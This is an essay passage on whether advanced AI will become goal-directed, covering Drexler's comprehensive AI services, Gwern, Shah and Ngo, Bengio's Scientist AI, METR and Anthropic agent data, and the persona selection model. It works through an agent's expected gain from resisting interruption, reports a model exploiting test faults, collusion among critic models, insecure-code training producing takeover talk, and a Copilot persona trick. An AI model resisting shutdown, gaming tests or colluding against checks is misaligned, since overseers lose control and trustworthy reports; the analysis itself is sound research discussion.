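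*Tools want to become agents* raises a problem for tools that make plans. Suppose a company asks one for the best way to reach a target with the money, staff and equipment it has. The tool is part of the equipment and may be cleverer than any of the staff, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent and put it in charge. This shows that a tool might recommend becoming an agent, but not that it would act to bring this about, and somebody at the company would still have to agree. But people who rely on a tool may agree too easily. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern warns that a tool's summary can leave out a drawback that matters to people, and that users check its answers less as they come to trust it.

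### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offered a much more detailed alternative. Drexler thought that writers on AI risk had modelled advanced AI too closely on a human mind, and he started instead from the way people produce AI.

AI systems come from research and development. Researchers find new methods, engineers use them to build a product, testers look for faults, and users' experience informs the next version. The product doesn't need to be able to do any of this itself.

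These products provide services, meaning they perform a bounded task on request and then stop. A translation system, for example, takes a text and produces a version in another language. To do this really well, it might need a deeper knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, but its task would still end once it had translated the last sentence.

Research and development also consists of tasks, such as designing a network, preparing data and comparing test results. As AI improves, it can take over more of them, and each improvement helps produce the next. AI could therefore progress very quickly without any system that, like Omohundro's self-improving machines, rewrites its own software.

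General ability then belongs to the whole collection of services rather than to any one of them. When somebody needs a service that doesn't exist, the development services build it. Drexler called the services "comprehensive" because together they could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. People can still order an agent, such as a system that drives a car, but nobody needs one to run the whole process. Karnofsky distinguished programs by whether they act, while Drexler's services may act as long as their tasks are bounded.

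Drexler accepted Bostrom's convergence thesis but pointed out that it covers only goals of indefinite scope and duration. The orthogonality thesis supports his argument, because it allows a superhuman intelligence to have the goal of translating one page. A service has no goal beyond its current job, so it gains nothing by resisting shutdown.

Drexler also disputed the idea that stronger optimisation must make AI more dangerous. He argued that optimising a system for one task can remove its capacity for others, as when engineers optimise a racing car for speed and leave no room for passengers. Similarly, if developers penalise an AI system for wasted computation, optimisation should strip out whatever its task doesn't require, leaving its components no spare time to plan for world domination.

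### How services could develop a drug

Nate Soares has used curing cancer as an example of a dangerous instruction, because a superintelligent system with that goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody needs to give the whole task to one system. Different people already do the many jobs in medical research, and different AI services could take them over. The table shows one way to divide up drug development.

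| Service | What it returns before it stops | Who or what decides the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Search the research literature | 20 proteins that a drug might act on | A research director picks three |
| Design molecules | 500 candidates for each protein | A fixed rule sends them all for safety screening |
| Predict side effects | A risk score for each molecule | A fixed rule drops those above a limit |
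| Criticise the remaining candidates | A list of objections to each | The director picks ten for the laboratory |
| Run laboratory tests | Measurements for the ten | The director picks one or starts again |
| Design a trial in patients | A plan, with expected benefits and harms | An ethics committee and a regulator approve or refuse it |
| Analyse the trial | An estimate of how well the drug works | The regulator, then doctors and patients |

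The service that predicts side effects could be superhuman at chemistry and still have no goal of getting the drug to patients. Drexler saw human approval as part of the task, because law and medical ethics require it. Other services could describe how each proposal would affect people, so that the director and the regulator know what they are approving.

Much depends on the last column. A fixed rule can handle routine decisions without a goal, and the director supplies the goal for the rest. But suppose the company replaces the director with a system that chooses every next step by how much it raises the chance of having an approved drug in ten years. That system would have a long horizon and a wide scope, and it could use all the other services. Budget cuts and a hesitant regulator would be obstacles to its goal. The seven services would be the same, but a goal-directed system would be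 using them.

### Can a collection of services have a goal?

Even without such a system at the top, an organisation whose parts have limited jobs can pursue a much larger goal. Few people who work for an oil company care about oil for its own sake, but the company still acquires land, lobbies governments and fights off takeovers.

Drexler gave several reasons not to treat a set of services as one agent. Services can compete for the same job or criticise each other's proposals, and a user can consult one about another, which would make no sense if they were a single agent. There is also no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one utility function, as the three directors whose votes went round in a circle illustrate. But a company with such a board can still buy land and resist takeovers, so a group that doesn't maximise utility may still seek power.

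Drexler agreed that an economy of services would drift towards Bostrom's convergent goals. Software survives if people find it useful, firms that provide good services gain resources, and competition improves technology. He called these tendencies "tropisms", the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light, and argued that an economy can have them without having a will. A drift that nobody is planning is unlikely to include steps such as hiding its purpose from regulators. Drexler still considered unintended agent-like behaviour a concern, and he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

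### Can people divide every task in advance?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) was sympathetic to part of Drexler's forecast. He thought services might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs long before any one system could do everything. But he saw a dilemma in the model, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

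Many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it constantly and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write about them. Researchers often get better results by training a network on a whole task than by dividing the task themselves, since nobody understands thinking well enough to know where the divisions should go. The network may develop specialised parts, but if people don't know what each part does, the parts aren't bounded services any more than the lobes of a human brain are.

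Ngo also pointed out that if many services need the same basic abilities, it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all. Developers have since done something like this with foundation models, large models that they train once on a broad range of data and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, criticises it for neglecting these models. A commenter on the piece went further and saw a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

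But a single network need not act as a single entity. One customer can use a model to translate a contract while another uses it to check a program for errors, and neither job has to affect the other. Drexler made a similar reply in 2023, observing that general ability makes specialised services easier to produce. However, foundation models weaken his argument from optimisation. A translation service built on one may also be able to plan, program and persuade, because leaving those abilities in is easier than removing them.

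Ngo's other main worry was the system that assigns the work. To combine services for an unfamiliar project, it would need a broad understanding of the world, and it might have to follow a plan for years. Shah replied that bounded services could do this job too. For example, one could propose the next step, another estimate its cost, and a third check the result. Shah and Ngo agreed that much of their disagreement came down to how well people can divide complex tasks. Drexler's model depends on this engineering question, which his report didn't settle.

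### Do tools lose to agents?

Gwern argues that competition will favour agents even where tools can do the work, partly because agents are faster. Suppose a ten-week project consists of nine weeks of machine work and one week of human review. The table shows what happens as the machines get faster but the review still takes a week.

| Speed of the machines | Machine time | Total with review | Effect of dropping the review |
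|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 9 weeks | 10 weeks | 1.1 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 0.9 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 2.1 times as fast |
| 100 times as fast | 0.09 weeks | 1.09 weeks | 12 times as fast |

As machines get better, the steps done by a person take up a larger share of the total time, so a company gains more by removing the person. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the time.

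People may also stop improving the results. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from several moves that the program suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misplaced click.

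Drexler expected people to let AI systems decide when to launch defensive missiles or make high-speed trades, because a slow response loses. Strategy is different because quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. If it offers five plans worth 96, 97, 98, 99 and 100 points, even someone who picks one at random loses only two points on average. People can also approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses, as nuclear planners do. Drexler thought senior decision-makers would want to keep their authority anyway.

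Chess suits Gwern's argument unusually well, since it has an exact measure of success and nobody outside the game suffers from a bad move. A drug company that skipped its regulator's review couldn't sell the drug, so it would not get ahead of its rivals. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the competitive pressure to remain. That seems right for trading and warfare, but less clear where the law requires every competitor to wait.

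Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose only to report its answer. Choosing actions also helps a system learn. Researchers who examine a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Similarly, AI systems do better when they can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a question, or which parts of an input to focus on.

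These choices need not involve a lasting goal about the world. One of Gwern's own examples is translation, where systems improved when they could return to the important parts of a sentence, and translation is also Drexler's standard example of a safe service. Gwern's argument shows that some kinds of search and selection make AI more capable, but it gives much less support to the prediction that capable AI will have a long horizon or a wide scope, which most of Bostrom's convergent goals require.

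### When a person supplies the goal

A simpler economic argument is that people have goals and want AI to help achieve them, so they will build goal-directed AI. Shah replied that this shows only that the person and the machine together will be goal-directed. In the arrangement Shah described, a person sets the machine's task each day. A research director and a machine could develop a drug over ten years this way without the machine ever having a goal that lasted more than a day. Jenner and Treutlein also counted people and AI as one system, but they did so to argue that goal-directed systems are coming, while Shah did so to show that the AI part needn't be goal-directed.

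Giving a human director the last word becomes harder to justify as the machine's judgment surpasses the director's. Suppose each judges which of two projects is better, and their mistakes are independent. If the director is right 80% of the time and the machine 70%, only the director is right in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases and only the machine is right in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, so the director should have the last word. Once the machine is right 95% of the time, only the director is right in 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of cases and only the machine is right in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. A director who overrules the machine will then be wrong about five times out of six.

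Shah therefore thought it would probably be best to delegate most or all decisions to a much more intelligent machine, which could then look mostly goal-directed. A person who accepts every task the machine suggests for the day no longer sets the goal, and any ten-year plan those tasks add up to comes from the machine. Ngo compared people in this position to a company's board whose chief executive makes the real decisions. Shah replied that people have significant control over chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal.

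The calculation also assumes that the director and the machine want the same thing. If the director can't be sure of this, the right to refuse is worth keeping even if it means turning down some good projects. Drexler similarly argued that handing over increasingly high-level decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits. But a company that keeps this protection bears the whole loss, while much of the benefit may go to other people.

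Shah took more seriously the argument that goal-directed systems can find methods nobody has thought of. An example is move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games, which no human expert had expected. Few other known approaches let AI exceed human performance. Shah suggested some alternatives that still needed research, such as systems that ask when they are unsure what people want, or that learn to reason as people do and then reason for much longer.

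### Drexler's later view and open agencies

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after language models had become widely useful. He thought its general picture had held up well, but he made some large concessions. Given what language models could do, he thought developers might reach general agents more directly than he had expected. His argument that such agents would be more complicated to build than services was also weaker, because a single system had turned out to have very broad abilities. He wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He said he had always meant to add to people's picture of advanced AI, not to dismiss their concerns about agents.

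He still saw no persuasive case for building one powerful, unified agent. He recommended what he called open agencies, which resemble organisations more than minds. In a drug project, for example, several models might propose research plans and others might look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, and more models would carry out limited parts of it while others checked the results. Some of these models could be agents in the commercial sense, but each would have its own role, and outsiders could inspect how the agency divided the work.

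The safety of such an agency depends on its critics differing from each other. Suppose five critics each have a 70% chance of noticing that a plan is dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the danger is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If they are copies of one foundation model with the same blind spot, the chance is 30%, the same as with a single critic.

Drexler argued in 2019 that secret cooperation between AI systems is fragile when there are many systems, they have different knowledge and roles, and they don't remember earlier rounds. In 2023 he added that developers can give language models different training and instructions, and needn't let them communicate or remember. These measures should make deliberate cooperation harder, but they may do less to prevent mistakes that the models share because they learned from the same data.

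### Scientist AI

Drexler's services are limited by their tasks. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with a different kind of limit. Scientist AI could understand the world in any depth but would have no preferences about it. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million.

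Scientist AI would answer questions by estimating probabilities. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes training it differently from present models, so that it learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". It could learn from a diary that the writer was afraid of dying, for example, without taking on the fear. This is meant to let it learn from human writing without imitating human goals.

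Training would also never reward the system for what its answers cause. Suppose a system publishes a forecast that a bank will fail, and frightened customers then withdraw their money and make it fail. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true in this way, the system could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. LawZero's method would give the system no credit for the effect of publishing its forecast, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. Separate code that people can audit would run any searches or other tools the larger system needed.

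In July 2026 a team led by Bengio released a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to give the predictor a hidden goal. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give coordinated misleading answers across many questions. Training would not push it towards this and would penalise the inaccurate probabilities required. Bengio also argues, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors.

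The last point resembles the counting arguments about power, and Thorstad's objection applies to it too. A small share of the possibilities means a small probability only if training doesn't favour that share. The 2026 paper tries to address this with claims about what training rewards, so its case depends on whether those claims hold for a large network. The team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that the result would have the same alignment failures as agents.

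Even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. Someone could write a short program that uses it to predict which of a hundred actions is most likely to make money, takes that action, and repeats the process the next day. Karnofsky noted that programmers can separate calculation from action, but a program like this would join them again. LawZero accepts that its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the predictor, and it is now researching agentic extensions.

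The project has grown quickly. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the C$300 million will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing equipment. But in November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that the researchers were still building Scientist AI. One of its main intended uses is to judge whether other AI systems' actions would cause harm and to block those that would. That would be valuable, but it assumes that other developers will have built agents.

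### Is goal-directedness a choice?

The services model is a good argument against the claim that superhuman ability *requires* a goal-directed agent. Translation, chemistry and much of AI research plausibly don't require one. The doubts about dividing complex tasks give reason to expect that services would be less efficient, but they don't prove that services can't do the work. But the goal-directedness premise is a forecast about what people will build. Drexler himself wrote in 2019 that superintelligent agents would probably appear "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to create them. Comprehensive services would make this easier, since they would include building agents.

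Goal-directedness is therefore at least partly a choice, though many developers will make it separately. Suppose twenty developers could each build a powerful agent with lasting goals, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one builds such an agent is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Whether one such agent could cause a disaster depends on how well everyone else's AI services could defend against it.

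Developers may also not be fully able to choose whether their AI is goal-directed. LawZero worries about "implicit agency", which is goal-seeking that arises from training even though nobody asked for it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because AI tends to behave more like an agent as developers train it to be more effective. If that is right, a company that wants a service could get a goal-directed agent instead.

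Shah concluded that if the forecast rests on cost and convenience, researchers can try to make the alternatives cheaper and persuade developers to use them. There would be no point in looking for another design if a theorem had shown that every superintelligent system must pursue goals. Governments can also change the incentives. Where the law requires human approval, as it does for new drugs, no company can gain time on its competitors by leaving people out.

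## What have developers built, and does it settle the forecast?

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Grace imagined a future in which the pressures towards goal-directed AI turn out to be too weak to matter. In that future, most customers want systems that only transform inputs, companies build these easily, and few systems are as agentic as people. Grace added that ethical and safety worries might put customers off anything more agentic, that vaguely agentic systems would cause little trouble, and that training would never unexpectedly produce an agent.

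Grace offered this as one possible future, without a date or a probability. Four years later, we can compare most of it with what developers have built.

### The rise of AI agents

In late 2023, Anthropic's language model Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photograph or search the internet. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work for more than 30 hours without help and build a complete office messaging app, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

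The best-known measure of this change comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a Berkeley research group that tests AI models, pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and estimates the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several leading models.

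| Model | Released | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every five months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable figures beyond that length.

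Cheating makes the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited faults in the test. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

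A 50% chance of success is a low standard for handing over work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for the best public models in early 2026 as task lengths of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1.5 hours at 80%. These figures come from a logistic curve, on which the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. The log-odds fall from ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 at 1.5 hours to 0 at 12 hours, which is three doublings, so they fall by about 0.46 per doubling. A 99% success rate requires log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, which is about ten doublings below 12 hours, or under a minute. This is only an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish 99% figures, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. But it illustrates how an agent can complete 12-hour tasks half the time and still need someone to check its work on small ones.

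Agents also do worse in real workplaces than in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the group's standard for its employees.

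The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work than METR's tests are. It gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent met that standard in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agents have improved quickly on this test, but the best one still fails on most projects.

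Agents now also work in large teams. Anthropic says that in its own tests Fable 5.2 ran loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A subagent is an AI agent that does one part of a job and reports back to the agent in charge.

### How much do people let agents do?

An agent that can work alone for hours will do so only if somebody lets it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions to find out how often people let agents work alone. By default, users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used Claude Code about 750 times did it in more than 40%.

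The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops or the user steps in. Anthropic attributes the difference to experienced users watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. But the longest turns had nearly doubled in length in three months. They had grown steadily, without jumping when a new model came out, so Anthropic suspects that people were giving the models less independence than the models could handle.

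Anthropic also examined about a million "tool calls" (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that other companies had built on its models. Of these, 73% involved a person in some way, 80% had at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic couldn't see the rest of its customers' systems.

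Use of agents has continued to grow. In a later report on about 235,000 Claude Code users, Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week using the tool.

### Checking the 2022 picture

| Grace's picture | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers mainly want systems that transform inputs | No longer true of the leading products |
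| Ethical and safety worries reduce demand for agents | Use has grown quickly despite the worries |
| Companies have no trouble building non-agentic systems | True for narrow tasks, unproven for the hardest |
| Vaguely agentic systems cause few problems | False |
| Systems as agentic as people are a small part of the economy | Probably still true |
| Training never produces an agent by surprise | A matter for experiments, not sales figures |

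Many customers still want simple transformations. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi passes on Anthropic's advice to use Haiku 5.5, one of its cheaper models, for bulk work such as classifying messages or extracting facts from documents. Text goes in and a label comes out, much as Grace imagined. But the customer is giving a narrow job to a general model, and someone else can give the same kind of model tools and run it as an agent. The ease of selling a non-agentic service therefore doesn't show that a company could easily build a very capable system that is non-agentic by nature. LawZero was still working on one in November 2026.

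The claim about few problems has held up worst. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that involved autonomous AI agents. Such incidents can do serious harm without supporting the goal-directedness premise, because if a criminal told the agent to break into a network, the goal is the criminal's.

Whether any AI system is as agentic as a person depends on which part of goal-directedness we compare. The best agents now rival skilled programmers at searching for ways to fix a faulty program. But a freelancer who finishes a project also wants to get paid, keep the client and have work next year. An agent can get a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index without wanting any of these things.

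### Long tasks and lasting goals

METR's phrase "time horizon" refers to how hard a task is, measured by how long a person would need for it. It doesn't mean how long the agent runs, since METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean how far ahead the agent looks, which is what matters for convergence. The length of a task doesn't determine how far into the future its goal extends. Someone can spend twelve hours on a jigsaw puzzle and care only about finishing it.

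Most of the record is compatible with Drexler's picture of bounded services. A freelance project has a brief, a delivery and an end, so an agent that completes one has performed a service on request, however long it took. Anthropic's data also suggest that agents mostly take their goals from users. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). When users interrupted it, about 5% of the interruptions were to change the requirements midway. An agent that resisted such changes would be a worse product, so commercial pressure works against that kind of goal-directedness.

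But a bounded task can still give an agent some convergent reasons. Suppose an agent is partway through a five-day job with 40 stages left, and it values each completed stage at 1. As in the earlier calculation about being switched off, there is a 20% chance that someone will stop it after the current stage, and preventing this would take one stage's worth of effort. Its expected gain from preventing the interruption is 0.2 × 39 − 1 = 6.8, even if it cares about nothing after the job ends. With five stages left, the gain is 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2. So as customers assign longer jobs, a system that valued finishing them would have more reason to resist interruption. This wouldn't apply to a system that valued doing what its user currently wanted.

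Other assignments have no natural end. The most autonomous uses that Anthropic found included checking the health of computer systems, watching an inbox for urgent messages and trading cryptocurrency for profit, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. An agent that checks an inbox every ten minutes and stops after each check is doing many short jobs. A trading agent might work the same way, or it might accept losses this week for profits next year, which would require a long horizon. Customers also want help with wider goals. Zvi reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and business, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business.

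The large teams of agents only partly fit Drexler's model. Each subagent does a limited piece of work, as he proposed, but an AI agent assigns that work, which was the research director's job in the drug company example. A lead agent that directs a thousand others for three days has taken over part of that job for the length of one assignment.

High scores on METR's tests are weak evidence of how agents would behave with more at stake. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real ones. A computer must be able to score every answer, no task involves other autonomous agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. An agent in such a test has no rivals and little reason to gather resources, so even a strong tendency to do so might never show.

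Grace also described a future that resembles 2026 more closely. In it, AI systems are everywhere, trading shares, making films, directing traffic and trying to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan strategically and forecast the market. But they behave like someone doing a job and rarely do anything shocking, because they don't follow any single goal consistently enough to take every opportunity to advance it. In this future people have built many agents, but the usual convergence arguments don't apply to them.

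An example with invented figures shows how the spread of agents should change a forecast. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought three futures equally likely: little pressure towards agents, agents that only do assigned jobs, and agents with lasting goals of their own. Suppose the forecaster also gave widespread agents by 2026 a probability of 20% in the first future and 90% in each of the others. Once agents had become widespread, the forecaster should lower the probability of the first future to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 10% and raise each of the others to 45%. Agents with lasting goals would then be more likely than they seemed in 2022, but no more likely than agents that only do assigned jobs.

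The record therefore supports the economic half of the case for goal-directed AI, much as Carlsmith and Tarsney expected. Customers pay for agents that can work out how to do a task and need less supervision, and they are beginning to pay for agents that keep working for days. There is much less evidence that they want agents to have goals that continue after the task is finished.

### Who decides how much to delegate?

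Some researchers expect people to keep control however capable AI becomes. The best-known statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as agents. They expect the economic effects to take decades, because it takes time to invent methods, turn them into products and get people to adopt those products. Even when AI is far more advanced, they expect people and organisations to stay in charge, with a growing share of human work spent controlling AI. They call this their median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

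Wladawsky-Berger (2025) highlights their complaint that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts that make it harder to think about advanced AI. A model's ability to plan a factory doesn't give it the authority to sign contracts or spend money. Somebody has to grant that authority, and can do so for some decisions but not others.

The reply *ai is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, which would make "normal" the wrong word.

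Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will continue to take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. The three researchers don't want institutions to refuse every request to delegate to AI, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also see a practical reason to keep people in charge of open-ended work, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced in their tests.

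Evidence from 2026 gives this view some support. People were involved in most of the tool calls that Anthropic examined. Faster, Please! argued in May that a new record for autonomy wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. According to The Indian Express, METR found in an 11-week investigation that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly thanks to help from AI. But METR also found that human researchers remained in control of the work.

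The usual reply is that competition will gradually eliminate these choices. Gwern made this argument about tools and agents in general. This could happen without anyone deciding that people should lose control. For example, ten firms might start at equal size. Nine require human approval for important decisions and grow by 10% a year, while the tenth lets its agents decide and grows by 30%. After ten years the tenth firm has 1.3¹⁰/(1.3¹⁰ + 9 × 1.1¹⁰) ≈ 37% of the market, and 76% after twenty, even though no firm has changed its policy.

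The example assumes that the firm without approvals never has a costly accident, that no law stops it, and that its advantage lasts for decades. Even then, people would have years to notice what was happening. The argument is stronger for AI development itself, where a lead may grow much faster and no regulator has to approve each step.

Anthropic found that people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Oversight could also weaken if AI speeds up its own development, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, developers would have less time to check each new model's safety before it starts helping to build the next.

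Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for all the leading laboratories to slow down together, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. The call suggests that competition limits what each laboratory feels able to do, since a company that was sure it could slow down alone without losing its position would need its rivals' agreement less.

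Even if competition leads companies to let AI systems act mostly without human approval, it might not give those systems lasting goals of their own. A company that lets an agent run its warehouse unsupervised every night will still want the agent to stop when the company sells the warehouse.

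## Do language models pursue goals or imitate those who do?

What a language model learns in training partly determines whether an AI agent built on it will stop when its owner wants it to. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, much of it by or about people with goals. The model might acquire goals of its own, or it might only learn to write as such people would. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for finishing tasks, which could give it goals that don't come from that text.

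### Predicting text

Pretraining scores a network only on how well it predicts existing documents, so gaining money or allies, or changing the world in any other way, can't improve its score.

Predicting text well requires some understanding of people. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports that, given 143 words of a new article, the base version of Llama 3.1 identified the journalist who wrote it, although the model had not been trained on the article. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda and David each want and know, but it doesn't have to want the job itself.

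The pseudonymous writer Janus turned this observation into a general account in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which compares a base model to the laws of physics. The laws determine where a thrown ball will land, but they don't aim it at anything. Similarly, the model determines how a text will continue, and characters with goals appear in that text. The same model that continues a story about a character plotting to seize a throne will continue a soup recipe just as readily. On this view, it makes sense to ask what the character wants, but there may be no answer to what the model wants.

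*Role play with large language models* (2023), by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues, applies a similar idea to chatbots. One of its examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user returns to the same point in the game several times and asks for the answer, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. A chatbot that says it wants to survive may likewise be playing one of many characters that would fit the conversation so far.

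Shanahan and his colleagues didn't conclude that chatbots are safe. If a model playing a character who is fighting for its life can send emails and spend money, the emails it sends and the payments it makes in that role have real effects. Even without such tools, characters can be alarming. In February 2024, people found that mentioning the name "SupremacyAGI" in a question could get Microsoft's Copilot to call itself that and demand worship. Microsoft blocked the trick within days.

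The simulator account therefore casts more doubt on lasting goals than on goal-directed behaviour. A character who appears for one conversation has little opportunity to pursue a goal over several years. But developers work hard to make the same character appear in every conversation.

### One character out of many

After pretraining, developers train a model to play a helpful assistant whenever a user talks to it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call their account of this the persona selection model. In this account, a base model can simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them. That character's traits then explain most of the behavior users see. Marks and colleagues credit the basic idea to Janus and Shanahan, among others.

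On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Suppose that a model gives a probability of 96% to a conscientious programmer, 3% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that these programmers would put a hidden security flaw in a program with probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 50%. After a single flawed program, the probability that the programmer is malicious rises to

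0.01 × 0.5 / (0.96 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 56%

If the user had asked for a flawed program, perhaps to teach a security class, all three programmers would have been about equally likely to write it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed.

When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, but not if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues think the comparison of training to updating probabilities is too strong if taken literally, because training can also teach a model new things.

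Some of their evidence comes from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger when this kind of training made the model behave badly. The same pattern appeared in response to quotations from morally questionable characters. Weakening the pattern improved the model's behaviour, and strengthening it made the behaviour worse. This suggests that the training had drawn on a kind of character the model had already learned.

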